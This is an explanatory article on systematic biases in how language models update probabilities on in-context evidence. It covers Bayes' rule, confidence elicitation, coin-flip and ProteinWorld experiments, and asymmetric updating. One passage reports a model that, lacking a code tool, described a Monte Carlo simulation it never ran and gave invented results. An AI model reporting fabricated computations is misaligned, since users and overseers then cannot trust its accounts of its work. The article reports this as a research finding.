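# Systematic biases in how language models update on evidence presented in context

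## What it means for a language model to update on evidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Its developers set the network's parameters, called weights, by training it on very large amounts of text. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model's context is the text the network has to work with, including the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents a search tool has fetched, and whatever the model has written so far.

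In-context updating is a change in a language model's answer or stated probability that comes from the context alone, with no change to the model's weights. It can happen because every prediction depends on the whole context. For example, a model might choose one of two latitudes for a town, then switch when told in the prompt that someone else chose the other.

Language models update on evidence whenever they read the news before forecasting an election, receive a user's objection, or weigh two sides of an argument. Researchers compare these updates with an ideal standard, usually Bayes' rule, and look for consistent departures in one direction. Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but a systematic bias does not, and someone who knows about it can predict the mistake or exploit it.

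### Bayes' rule and a disagreeing adviser

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a claim are its odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which is why many experiments report log-odds.

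In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, at a difficulty where the model got about 75% right. A second prompt then reported the answer of another language model, the adviser, along with its accuracy. Suppose the model gives option B a probability of 75%, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers A. The adviser had a 30% chance of answering A if B is correct and a 70% chance if A is correct, so the likelihood ratio for B is 3/7. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 1 by 3/7 gives posterior odds of 9 to 7, or a probability of 9/16 (56.25%). The model should therefore keep its answer, but with much less confidence.

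If the adviser had answered B, the odds would have risen to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. So disagreement lowers the probability by 18.75 percentage points, while agreement raises it by only 12.5, although the two are equally strong evidence. Measuring updates in percentage points makes a perfect reasoner who starts at 75% look oversensitive to disagreement. Any comparison of how models respond to supporting and opposing evidence has to correct for this.

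The 56.25% figure also depends on the two models' errors being independent. The experiment's prompt gives some reason to doubt this, because it describes the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset. (The adviser was fictional, and the experimenters chose its answers.) *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents two models with no publicly stated relationship that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. It also reports that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models.

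If their errors were independent, the adviser would repeat 30% of the model's mistakes. If it instead repeats 60% of them, with both accuracies unchanged, the two disagree on 25% of questions and the model is right on 15%, so the correct posterior for the model's answer is 60%. If the adviser repeats 80% of the mistakes, the correct posterior is about 67%. A model that lowers its confidence only to 67% has under-reacted by the experimenters' formula, but it may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the information in the prompt.

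Dependence matters just as much when several reports agree. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses artificial problems in which each source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. The problems vary in how strongly the errors of reports from the same source are correlated. From a starting point of 50%, the correct posterior after three agreeing reports is roughly 86% when that correlation is zero, because they count as three independent reports. It falls to roughly 74% at a correlation of 0.3 (equivalent to 1.70 independent reports), 69% at 0.6 (1.27 reports), and 65% when the reports are copies (one report). A reader told only that three reports agree cannot tell which posterior is correct.

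### Getting a probability out of a model

A posterior needs a number, and there is more than one way to get it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the methods into three families, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*:

- Stated probability: the researcher asks how confident the model is, and the model writes "75%".
- Token probability: the researcher asks for "True" or "False" and reads off the probability the network gives to the token "True".
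- Repeated sampling: the researcher asks who directed the film 100 times and counts. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, the estimate is about 95%.

Each has variants. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten verbal labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a band of probabilities. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to approximate repeated sampling with less compute by asking the model how many times out of ten it would call a statement true.

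These methods do not agree well. On the same items, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token confidence. Token confidence also varies with the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer constant and changed only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed which of the two measures looked better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual rate of correct answers.

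How a study measures a model's confidence can determine what it finds about updating. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, using token probabilities, sampling and stated confidence. When the evidence led to the right answer by luck or bad reasoning, the first two measures showed a marginal rise in confidence, while stated confidence did not change significantly.

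Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that a model that states a prior of 100% cannot raise it, so supporting evidence will seem to have had no effect. Asking for five candidate probabilities with weights made such extreme answers rarer in all 15 model configurations Jhang tested, though in most of them it also reduced the measured change in probability. Jhang also introduced the same fact either as something the model had "learned" or with the words "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 configurations, the hearsay version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less. Some discount is surely right, since hearsay is weaker evidence, but how large it should be is a separate question.

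Researchers also have to decide whether to collect the prior and the posterior in one chat or two. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers followed the rules of probability. For almost every model and rule tested, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation when the questions were asked in separate chats. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Part of an apparent update between chats may therefore be only inconsistency between them. In a single chat, however, the model can see its earlier answer, which can itself shift its confidence.

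In most of this literature, a model's "belief" is a commitment it makes in its output. Atwell and colleagues define beliefs as elicited probabilities and take no position on what lies behind them. If a model outputs 70%, then 95% after a user voices an opinion, researchers can study the jump regardless of what caused it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) also studies expressed belief, using a second model to score the confidence in the first model's reasoning. Whether a model has beliefs in the sense that people do is an open philosophical question. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), the answer depends on whether the model has internal states that count as defective simply because they are false. Keeling and Street think models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but find the present evidence inconclusive. They add that even if such states exist, the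 standard methods may fail to track them.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captures all the information the model has about the diagnosis, the decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. The decisions did add some, but only a little for the strongest models. This is decent evidence that a strong model's stated probability is connected to the decisions it makes, at least in diagnostic tasks like these.

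### Where the correct posterior comes from

Researchers can compare the model's probability with an external benchmark, in which the experimenter sets every probability in the problem and computes the posterior exactly. Filbry and colleagues did this in ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds with made-up protein classes and laboratory tests. The prompt gives the prior and fully describes how each test behaves, so there is one right answer, and the model cannot have memorised it because the worlds are invented.

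The other option is a coherence benchmark, which the researcher computes from the model's own numbers. Atwell and colleagues ask separately for the prior probability of an outcome X, for the probability of the evidence E if X is true, and for the probability of E if X is false. They then calculate:

P*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not-X) × P(not-X)]

The error is the distance between this figure and the posterior the model states. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use a similar method with token probabilities. They measure the probability that "Jane Austen" follows "My favourite author is" before and after the model sees a line about preferring social observers. In a separate run, they measure the probability of that line following each author's name. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026),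 in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also calculate their reference from the models' own priors and likelihoods.

A model might assign a claim a probability of 50% before reading some evidence and 90% after. When prompted separately, it assigns the evidence a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. These probabilities give a likelihood ratio of 2 and a posterior of 67%, so the update is much too large by the coherence benchmark. But if the true likelihood ratio is 9, the correct posterior is 90%, and the model's answer is exactly right by the external benchmark.

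Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different things. An external benchmark can show that a model reached the wrong number, but only where someone knows the true probabilities, which mostly means artificial problems. It also assumes that the model accepts the figures in the prompt, which is doubtful in the case of the adviser trained on the same dataset. A coherence benchmark can also be used for moral questions and for forecasts nobody can yet check. But a model with absurd likelihoods passes if it applies them consistently, and a model can fail merely because the researcher's questions elicited poor estimates of its likelihoods.

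Many experiments mix the two benchmarks. Kumaran and colleagues took the prior from the model's own token probabilities and the likelihood from the accuracy given in the prompt. Some datasets contain too little information for either benchmark. Jhang's sentence pairs have human labels for whether a new fact should raise or lower a probability, but not by how much, so Jhang doesn't claim that any model updated too much or too little.

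### Tests that need no correct answer

Two properties of ideal updating can be checked without knowing the right posterior.

Order invariance applies to exchangeable data. Data are exchangeable if every reordering of the sequence has the same probability, so that the order carries no information. For example, heads, heads, tails should leave a reasoner with the same estimate of a coin's bias as tails, heads, heads. By contrast, a news story followed by its correction is not exchangeable, so a model that treats the later item differently has not made a mistake. Researchers therefore have to establish that the data are exchangeable before they can call an order effect a bias.

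The martingale property is the rule that a reasoner's expected posterior equals its prior. If a reasoner can predict which way the evidence will move its belief on average, it should already have changed that belief. In the adviser example, a model that gives B a probability of 75% should expect the adviser to answer A with probability 40% and B with probability 60%. Its probability for B would be 56.25% after the first answer and 87.5% after the second, so its expected posterior is 0.4 × 56.25% + 0.6 × 87.5% = 75%.

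Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, apply the idea to predictions of data. Their example is a drug trial with results from 50 of 100 patients. If a model invents results for some of the missing patients and then predicts the result for a real one, its prediction, averaged over many such inventions, should match the one it would have made without them, because invented results add no new information. They found violations of this condition in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *From Drift to Coherence* describes a later test in which predictions drifted at first and settled after enough resampling.

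He and colleagues instead collect a model's priors and posteriors over many questions and fit a line that predicts the size of each update from the prior. If the martingale property holds, the line's slope is zero. A positive slope means that the model tends to move further towards the side it already leans to, which they define as belief entrenchment.

Neither test is enough, because a model that ignores all evidence passes both. The regression has another weakness. The martingale property concerns what the reasoner expects, while the regression uses what actually happened. If a model gives 90% to claims of which only 70% turn out true, good evidence will lower those probabilities on average. The updates are then predictable because the prior is wrong, even if every update follows Bayes' rule. He and colleagues cite coin-flip experiments by Gupta and colleagues in which models began with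 a biased view of the coin but still updated soundly once they had seen enough flips.

### Prior, likelihood and combination errors

A wrong posterior can come from a bad prior, a bad likelihood, or a bad way of combining the two. If the model ends at 30% for B in the adviser problem, where the benchmark is 56.25%, any of these faults could explain the error.

| Fault | Prior odds for B | Likelihood ratio | Calculation | Posterior for B |
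| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3/7 | 3 × 3/7 | 56.25% |
| Prior: the model started at 50% | 1 | 3/7 | 1 × 3/7 | 30% |
| Likelihood: the model took the adviser to be 87.5% accurate | 3 | 1/7 | 3 × 1/7 | 30% |
| Combination: the model dropped its prior | 3 | 3/7 | 3/7 alone | 30% |

The vocabulary for combination errors comes from research on people. Psychologists call moving too little "conservatism" and giving the prior too little weight "base-rate neglect". *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) sets out the standard formula, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. In log-odds it is:

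log posterior odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log prior odds

Bayes' rule is the case where both weights equal 1. An α below 1 means under-reaction to the evidence, an α above 1 means over-reaction, and a β below 1 means base-rate neglect. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) made the same kind of measurement on nine language models and found that the weight on the prior was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all of them. The weight also depended on the apparent source of the evidence. Gemma-4-E4B gave its prior a weight of 0.60 when a user supplied the information and 0 when a software tool did.

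Fitted weights can mislead, however, when the researcher and the model use different likelihoods. If the researcher enters the adviser's accuracy as 70% but the model treated it as 87.5%, the regression will return an α of about 2.3 even if the model combined its numbers perfectly. The researcher could then mistake an error in the likelihood for an error in combination, and fixing one may not fix the other.

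Some designs keep the parts of an update separate. *BASIL* elicits each quantity separately. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes a method in which the model only estimates how well the evidence fits each outcome and ordinary code applies Bayes' rule, so any remaining error must lie in the model's estimates. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice and the output alone does not reveal which step failed. They compared two versions of a model that recommends flights to a user with unknown preferences, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the user's true choices. The Bayesian-trained version matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time and the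 other 69%. When the researchers decoded each network's estimate of the user's preferences, they found that the weaker version had poorer estimates and also used them less well. Transplanting the better estimates into it closed only part of the gap.

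## Reacting too little or too much to evidence

The response ratio compares the size of an update with the size it should have had:

response ratio = observed shift / Bayesian shift

A response ratio of 1 means the model made a Bayesian update. A ratio below 1 means it under-reacted, a ratio above 1 means it over-reacted, and a negative ratio means it moved the wrong way. Log-odds are the natural scale for a claim that is either true or false, because evidence of equal strength then calls for a shift of equal size whether it supports or opposes the claim. In the adviser example, under Bayes' rule the model should move from 75% to 56.25%, a shift of −0.85 in natural log-odds. A model that stops at 65% has moved by −0.48, so its response ratio is 0.57.

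A model can also reach a ratio of 1 by accident. If it gives the adviser's answer only 0.6 of its proper weight in Grether's formula, and its own prior only 0.69, the two errors cancel and it lands almost exactly on 56.25%. A similar pair of errors appears in poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's hand 1,084 times. Its answers were slightly closer to the probabilities given by the cards alone than to those a Bayesian would reach after watching the opponent's play, which suggests under-reaction. But they also strayed from the card probabilities, which Ilanyan and Jain call severe base-rate neglect.

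A model's response ratio can also depend on how the prompt presents the earlier evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models the results of 64 coin flips, followed by 16 new ones, and asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. The new flips are 16 of 80, so they should get about 20% of the weight. Qwen3.8-27B's answers gave the earlier flips the weight of only 28 flips when the prompt listed them one by one, and the weight of 107 when it gave just the totals. If the model's estimate is a weighted average of old and new, the new flips got 36% of the weight in the first case and 13% in the second, which are response ratios of about 1.8 and 0.65.

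### Coin flips and faulty priors

The best evidence that language models can update soundly also comes from coin-flip experiments. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, assign to "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails, averaged over 50 wordings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". When the prompt then listed flips of a biased coin, predictions moved towards the true bias. Three flips made a significant difference, but even after 100 the predictions did not fully match the bias. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors and little of it to poor updating.

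Researchers can easily mistake a poor prior for under-reaction. For example, a model might start with a 70% estimate for heads, held as firmly as if it had seen ten flips. After 20 real flips with only five heads, its estimate should be (7 + 5)/(10 + 20), or 40%. A researcher who assumes that every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at the start expects (1 + 5)/(2 + 20), or 27%, and would conclude that the model had moved too little. The initial lean towards heads may also come from writers mentioning heads more often, since a language model predicts text, rather than from a mistaken view about coins.

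The same models did much worse when the prompt stated the bias in words ("When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time"). Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did better, mainly when X was close to 0 or 100.

In another test, the coin changed halfway through 100 flips, from 75% heads to 25%. A Bayesian who counts every flip equally adapts slowly to such a change. The models' predictions were better fitted by a rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new flip. If γ is 0.9, all the past flips together never count for more than ten new ones. Discounting old flips is sensible when the coin changes, but it is an over-reaction to recent flips when the coin stays the same.

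### Coherence rises with scale, but updates stay small

Imran and colleagues scored models with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation across 6,460 combinations between how far the log-odds should have moved and how far they did. It ranged from 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it rose with the logarithm of model size (a correlation of 0.906).

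However, the correlation doesn't measure how far a model moves relative to how far it should. A model that always moved a third as far as it should would get a perfect score. The slope of the fitted line does measure this, and is in effect an average response ratio. For the tabulated models it was between 0.295 and 0.482, so even the best of them moved, on average, less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. The models also moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases.

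These results don't establish that the models underreact to evidence. The slope was lowest where the evidence sentences were least probable, which suggests that the choice of sentences contributed to the low slope. Noise may also have lowered it, because the probability of a whole sentence is a noisy measure of a likelihood, and noise in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. If half the variation in the measured likelihood ratios were noise, a perfect updater would show a slope of 0.5.

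The evidence for the rise with scale is also limited, because all the models were small by current standards and had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions. An earlier study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no gain in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier study's error-based score penalised GPT-4 for making more confident predictions.

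### When breaking Bayes' rule gives better answers

Chen and colleagues treat a language model as a rule for processing information: a prior and some evidence go in, and a posterior comes out. Their information processing gap is the distance between that posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own priors and likelihoods. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is:

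KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

It is zero when the two agree, and it becomes very large when q gives almost no probability to something p considers likely.

Chen and colleagues had models take in evidence in several ways. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned shortcut. Surprisingly, the shortcuts often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong, so calculating correctly from them gives wrong answers.

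The agreeing reports in Shao and colleagues' problems show how that can happen. If a model mistakes three copies of one report for independent reports, Bayes' rule raises its probability from 50% to 86%, when the right answer is 65%. A model that stops at 70% has a response ratio of only 0.46 by its own likelihoods, but it is much closer to the right answer than one that follows Bayes' rule. Under-reaction can roughly correct for evidence that the model overcounts, and a researcher who removed it without fixing the likelihoods would make the answers worse.

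### Evidence that arrives over many turns

In most conversations, evidence arrives a piece at a time. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, as evidence accumulated turn by turn. In the coin task, each model saw 100 flips and had to predict the next one after each partial history. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% for coins that were only moderately biased.

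That looks like a switch from under-reaction to over-reaction as models grow, but the wording of the question could also explain the apparent over-reaction. The prompt said "Predict the next flip" and offered heads and tails as options. The researchers treated the probability the model gave "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model could put nearly all its probability on heads even if it had estimated the bias correctly.

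Samanta and colleagues also gave the models 50 film ratings by an unknown user, with the titles hidden. The models had to work out which of four types the user belonged to and predict a rating for another film. The error here is the total variation distance from the Bayesian answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Error on user type | Error on predicted rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
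| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user's type but worse at giving the probabilities of that user's next rating. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the prompt described each type by its average ratings while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. But models of every size got the same averages, so this does not explain why the error grew with size. A tendency to favor the single most likely option would explain the results for both ratings and coins. Training on a Bayesian assistant's answers can improve a model's recommendations without necessarily making its probabilities more accurate.

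Smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when they received the same flips one per turn instead of all at once, so their errors on the coin task come partly from how the flips were presented.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models updated well at first but got worse over time. In one of their games, the opponent is one of two types, and the prompt gives each type's probability of playing A or B. If one type plays A 70% of the time and the other 30%, each A should multiply the odds on the first type by 7/3. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the opponent's likely type from the network's internal activity.

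For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope of the decoded updates was about 1 in the early rounds, which is the right size, and later fell below 1. The coherence coefficient of the decoded beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10, and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game with hidden identities. The models' stated beliefs started out less coherent than the decoded ones and also got worse.

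Some of this decay may come from how it was measured. At 99%, multiplying the odds by 7/3 should take a model only to 99.6%, even though the update in log-odds is as large as it would be from 50%. A slightly imprecise probe would miss the change, and the model would seem to have stopped responding. The basic prompt for these games also included a warning that players may adapt their strategies, although the opponents never did. A model that allowed for adaptation would keep moving its odds back towards even, so it would seem to respond less and less when compared with a benchmark that assumes a fixed opponent. There may still be a real decline, but these two problems make its size uncertain.

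### ProteinWorld, reasoning and code

All of these results could occur because the models answer without calculating. Filbry and colleagues tested this by running the same problems with and without reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

The researchers generated five versions of ProteinWorld, each with eight protein classes and six laboratory experiments. Each class was the hidden answer once per version, for 40 runs in total. In each round the model chose an experiment, saw the result and gave a new posterior. The researchers compared the model with two Bayesian calculations. One used the model's experimental results, so any difference came from updating alone. The other also chose its own experiments, which showed the practical effect of bad updating.

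In a companion game of 20 Questions, models tried to identify 40 animals, one per game, from yes-or-no answers. Nobody can list the true probability of a "yes" for every animal and every possible question, so the benchmark used the model's own likelihoods for this game.

Without reasoning, all five models ended both games with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than the Bayesian agent, and the weaker models almost never identified the animal. For example, one small problem started with four equally likely proteins. A test result made a protein called Xylocorein about 29 times as likely as one called Nebulase and nearly ruled out the other two, so the correct posterior was 96.7% to 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% to 35.7%. It picked the right protein, but its response ratio was only 0.17. In other cases, models put too much probability on the leading protein.

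With reasoning switched on, Gemma calculated each likelihood and got the correct posterior to three decimal places. On the simpler ProteinWorld problems, the three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer regardless of how many experiments they were given. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model ran out of space before finishing. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking already correct answers.

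The gains were smaller in 20 Questions, where Gemma stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also reports large gains from reasoning when models draw inferences, but only modest ones when they choose what to look at next.

Reasoning was not enough for the harder version of ProteinWorld. There the hidden properties depend on each other in complicated ways, and no formula gives the likelihoods. The standard remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws many random cases and averages over them. These are the posteriors Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for one such problem:

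| Protein | Bayesian posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning only, the model set up the problem correctly and named the right method, but then described a simulation it could not run and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it worked with average values and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the answer. This mistake is especially serious because later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Once it could run Python, the model wrote a correct simulation with a million draws per protein, and its estimates for all four proteins were within 1.5 percentage points of the correct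 probabilities. Another model, Gemma, recognised that it had no code tool and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing results.

So when a problem specifies every probability, the large failures seem to come mostly from models not doing the calculation. This is an important qualification to the unfavourable results above, many of which come from models answering immediately.

### How firmly a model holds an answer

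Two reasoners can give the same probability and still update by very different amounts on the same new evidence. Suppose both start out treating all biases of a coin as equally likely. After k heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A reasoner who has seen one head in two flips and one who has seen 20 heads in 40 therefore both give 50%, but one more head raises the first reasoner's probability to 60% and the second's only to about 51%.

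Li and colleagues call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of observations it is worth the weight. To measure the weight, they add m new flips and fit how the next estimate depends on the old and new proportions of heads:

new estimate = c + a × old proportion + S × new proportion

weight = m × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old flips and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. A model over-reacts to the new flips if its weight is below 64 and under-reacts if its weight is above 64.

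They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. In six of them, they picked cases where a full record of 64 flips and a summary of the totals had led to nearly the same estimate, and then added the same 16 flips to both. In four models, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one. In Qwen3-32B, the two moved about the same distance, but the record and the summary had very different weights when the question changed. Across all nine models, 64 flips had a weight of 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. The largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

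Some difference between a full record and a summary may be defensible, since only the full record would show whether the coin's bias had changed over time. But that can't explain why the wording of the question matters so much. In the largest model, a summary of 64 flips had a weight of 9 when the question was how many heads to expect in 100 tosses and 25 when it was the probability of heads on the next toss, even though the two questions have the same Bayesian answer.

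Li and colleagues propose that the models make a fresh estimate each time from the text in the context, and keep no count of the evidence behind an answer. Results from reasoning mode support this account. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote the counts into the context and answered from the total. The 64 flips then had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount.

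Of three more recent proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 both gave weights near 64, the latter with a reasoning step that users cannot switch off. GPT-6 Sol still gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the matching record. So when a system shortens a long conversation to a summary, the summary may preserve the model's current answer but change how easily the next message overturns it.

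### Evidence in ordinary prose

ProteinWorld's prompts contain every probability the model needs. When it reads news articles or medical histories, the model instead has to judge how much more probable the text is if a claim is true than if it is false, and how much of the text repeats what it has already read. Reasoning and code can fix the calculation without improving either judgement. For example, a forecasting model may under-react to news because its likelihood ratio is too close to 1, even if its arithmetic is correct.

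GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet updated by about the right amount on one everyday problem. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told the models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Their second estimates were close to the posterior implied by their own priors and likelihoods.

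The test was easy, though, because in at least 99% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the posterior 100% whatever the prior. The order of the questions still made a difference. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it had to state the likelihoods first, but the median posterior was 95% when that question came last.

The older GPT models that Kim and colleagues tested were worse at handling evidence of mixed quality. Supporting passages raised their confidence, and stated confidence was higher when the passage came from a more credible source. But a passage belonging to a different question lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%. Irrelevant evidence should produce no Bayesian shift, so the response ratio is undefined and any systematic movement is over-reaction. The drop in confidence partly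 reflected worse performance, because the passage also lowered the model's accuracy from 67% to 53%.

Results on conflicting evidence are harder to interpret. On school maths problems, a wrong worked solution raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The confidence figures are for whatever answer the model gave. If it switched to the answer in the wrong solution, its confidence in its original answer may well have fallen sharply, and the average would not show this.

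BayesBench also has a medical task, in which models assess how urgent a patient's symptoms are. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models put many middling cases in the extreme categories. Depending on the model, they mistook between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases for emergencies. This fits the overshooting on coins, but these cases have no known posterior, so nobody can calculate a response ratio. A model might also choose the higher category because missing an emergency is worse than a false alarm.

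Researchers can ask a model to estimate the missing likelihoods itself, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a careful way to do this with search results. The model judges each new result given everything it has already retrieved, which should reduce double counting. The prompt leaves out the current probability so that it cannot influence how the model judges the evidence.

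*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether reasoning models keep their advantage without stated likelihoods. It had reasoning models choose a series of biochemistry experiments, with more or less background information in the prompt. The background helped only a little, which could have meant that the models relied on it too heavily and neglected the data, or that they dropped it as soon as data arrived. Their stated beliefs, which matched their choices well, suggested that they over-reacted to the data. They updated too much overall, and tended to update against whatever they had favoured before.

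As with He and colleagues' regression, both signs can also come from overconfident priors. The largest movement came at the first step, when the models went from relying on background knowledge alone to having some data, and an overconfident prior would cause the most error there. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to know how strong the evidence was, which ordinary prose leaves out.

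## Asymmetric updating on good and bad news

An average response ratio can hide a bias. A model that moves 1.5 times as far as it should on good news and half as far as it should on bad news may average out at 1, yet its estimates will drift towards the good news. Asymmetric updating means moving further on one kind of evidence than on equally strong evidence of the opposite kind. Researchers apply the idea to three contrasts that are easy to confuse:

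- Valence: whether the news is good or bad for somebody.
- Direction: whether the news raises or lowers the probability in question.
- Agreement: whether the news supports or opposes the view the model already holds.

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of needing a ventilator at 20%, and the patient's breathing then gets worse. The news is bad, raises the probability, and goes against the model's estimate that the patient probably won't need a ventilator. The same news would have supported an earlier estimate of 80%, and it would have lowered the probability if the question had been about avoiding a ventilator. A model that over-reacts in the original case may be oversensitive to bad news, to evidence that raises a probability, or to evidence against its current estimate, and one such case can't show which.

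*Belief updating* tested whether people respond differently to good and bad news when everything else is held constant. Participants with the same prior saw the same signal, but they stood to earn money from different outcomes, so the signal was good news for some and bad news for others. Their updates showed no asymmetry and were close to Bayes' rule on average, although some earlier research had found that people give too much weight to good news about themselves.

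A model can also be optimistic without updating asymmetrically. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 scenarios and their inversions. Fourteen models leaned towards the good outcome, and only Anthropic's frontier models leaned towards the bad one. This bias is in the probabilities the models assign, not in how they revise them after news.

### The two-rate learning model

The first evidence of optimistic updating in language models came from games in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The player never states an estimate, so researchers infer one from the choices. They usually do so with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 account of learning from psychology:

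new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The value is what the player expects a machine to pay. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the machine pays more than expected. At a learning rate of 0, the player ignores the outcome, and at a rate of 1, the latest reward replaces everything learned before. The two-rate version uses a learning rate of α+ for positive prediction errors and α− for negative ones. If α+ is larger, the player learns more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments.

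A second equation turns values into choices:

probability of choosing A = e^(βV_A) / (e^(βV_A) + e^(βV_B))

Here V_A and V_B are the values of the two machines, and β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the player picks the one with the higher value. Researchers look for the learning rates and the β that best explain the player's choices.

### Claude at the slot machines

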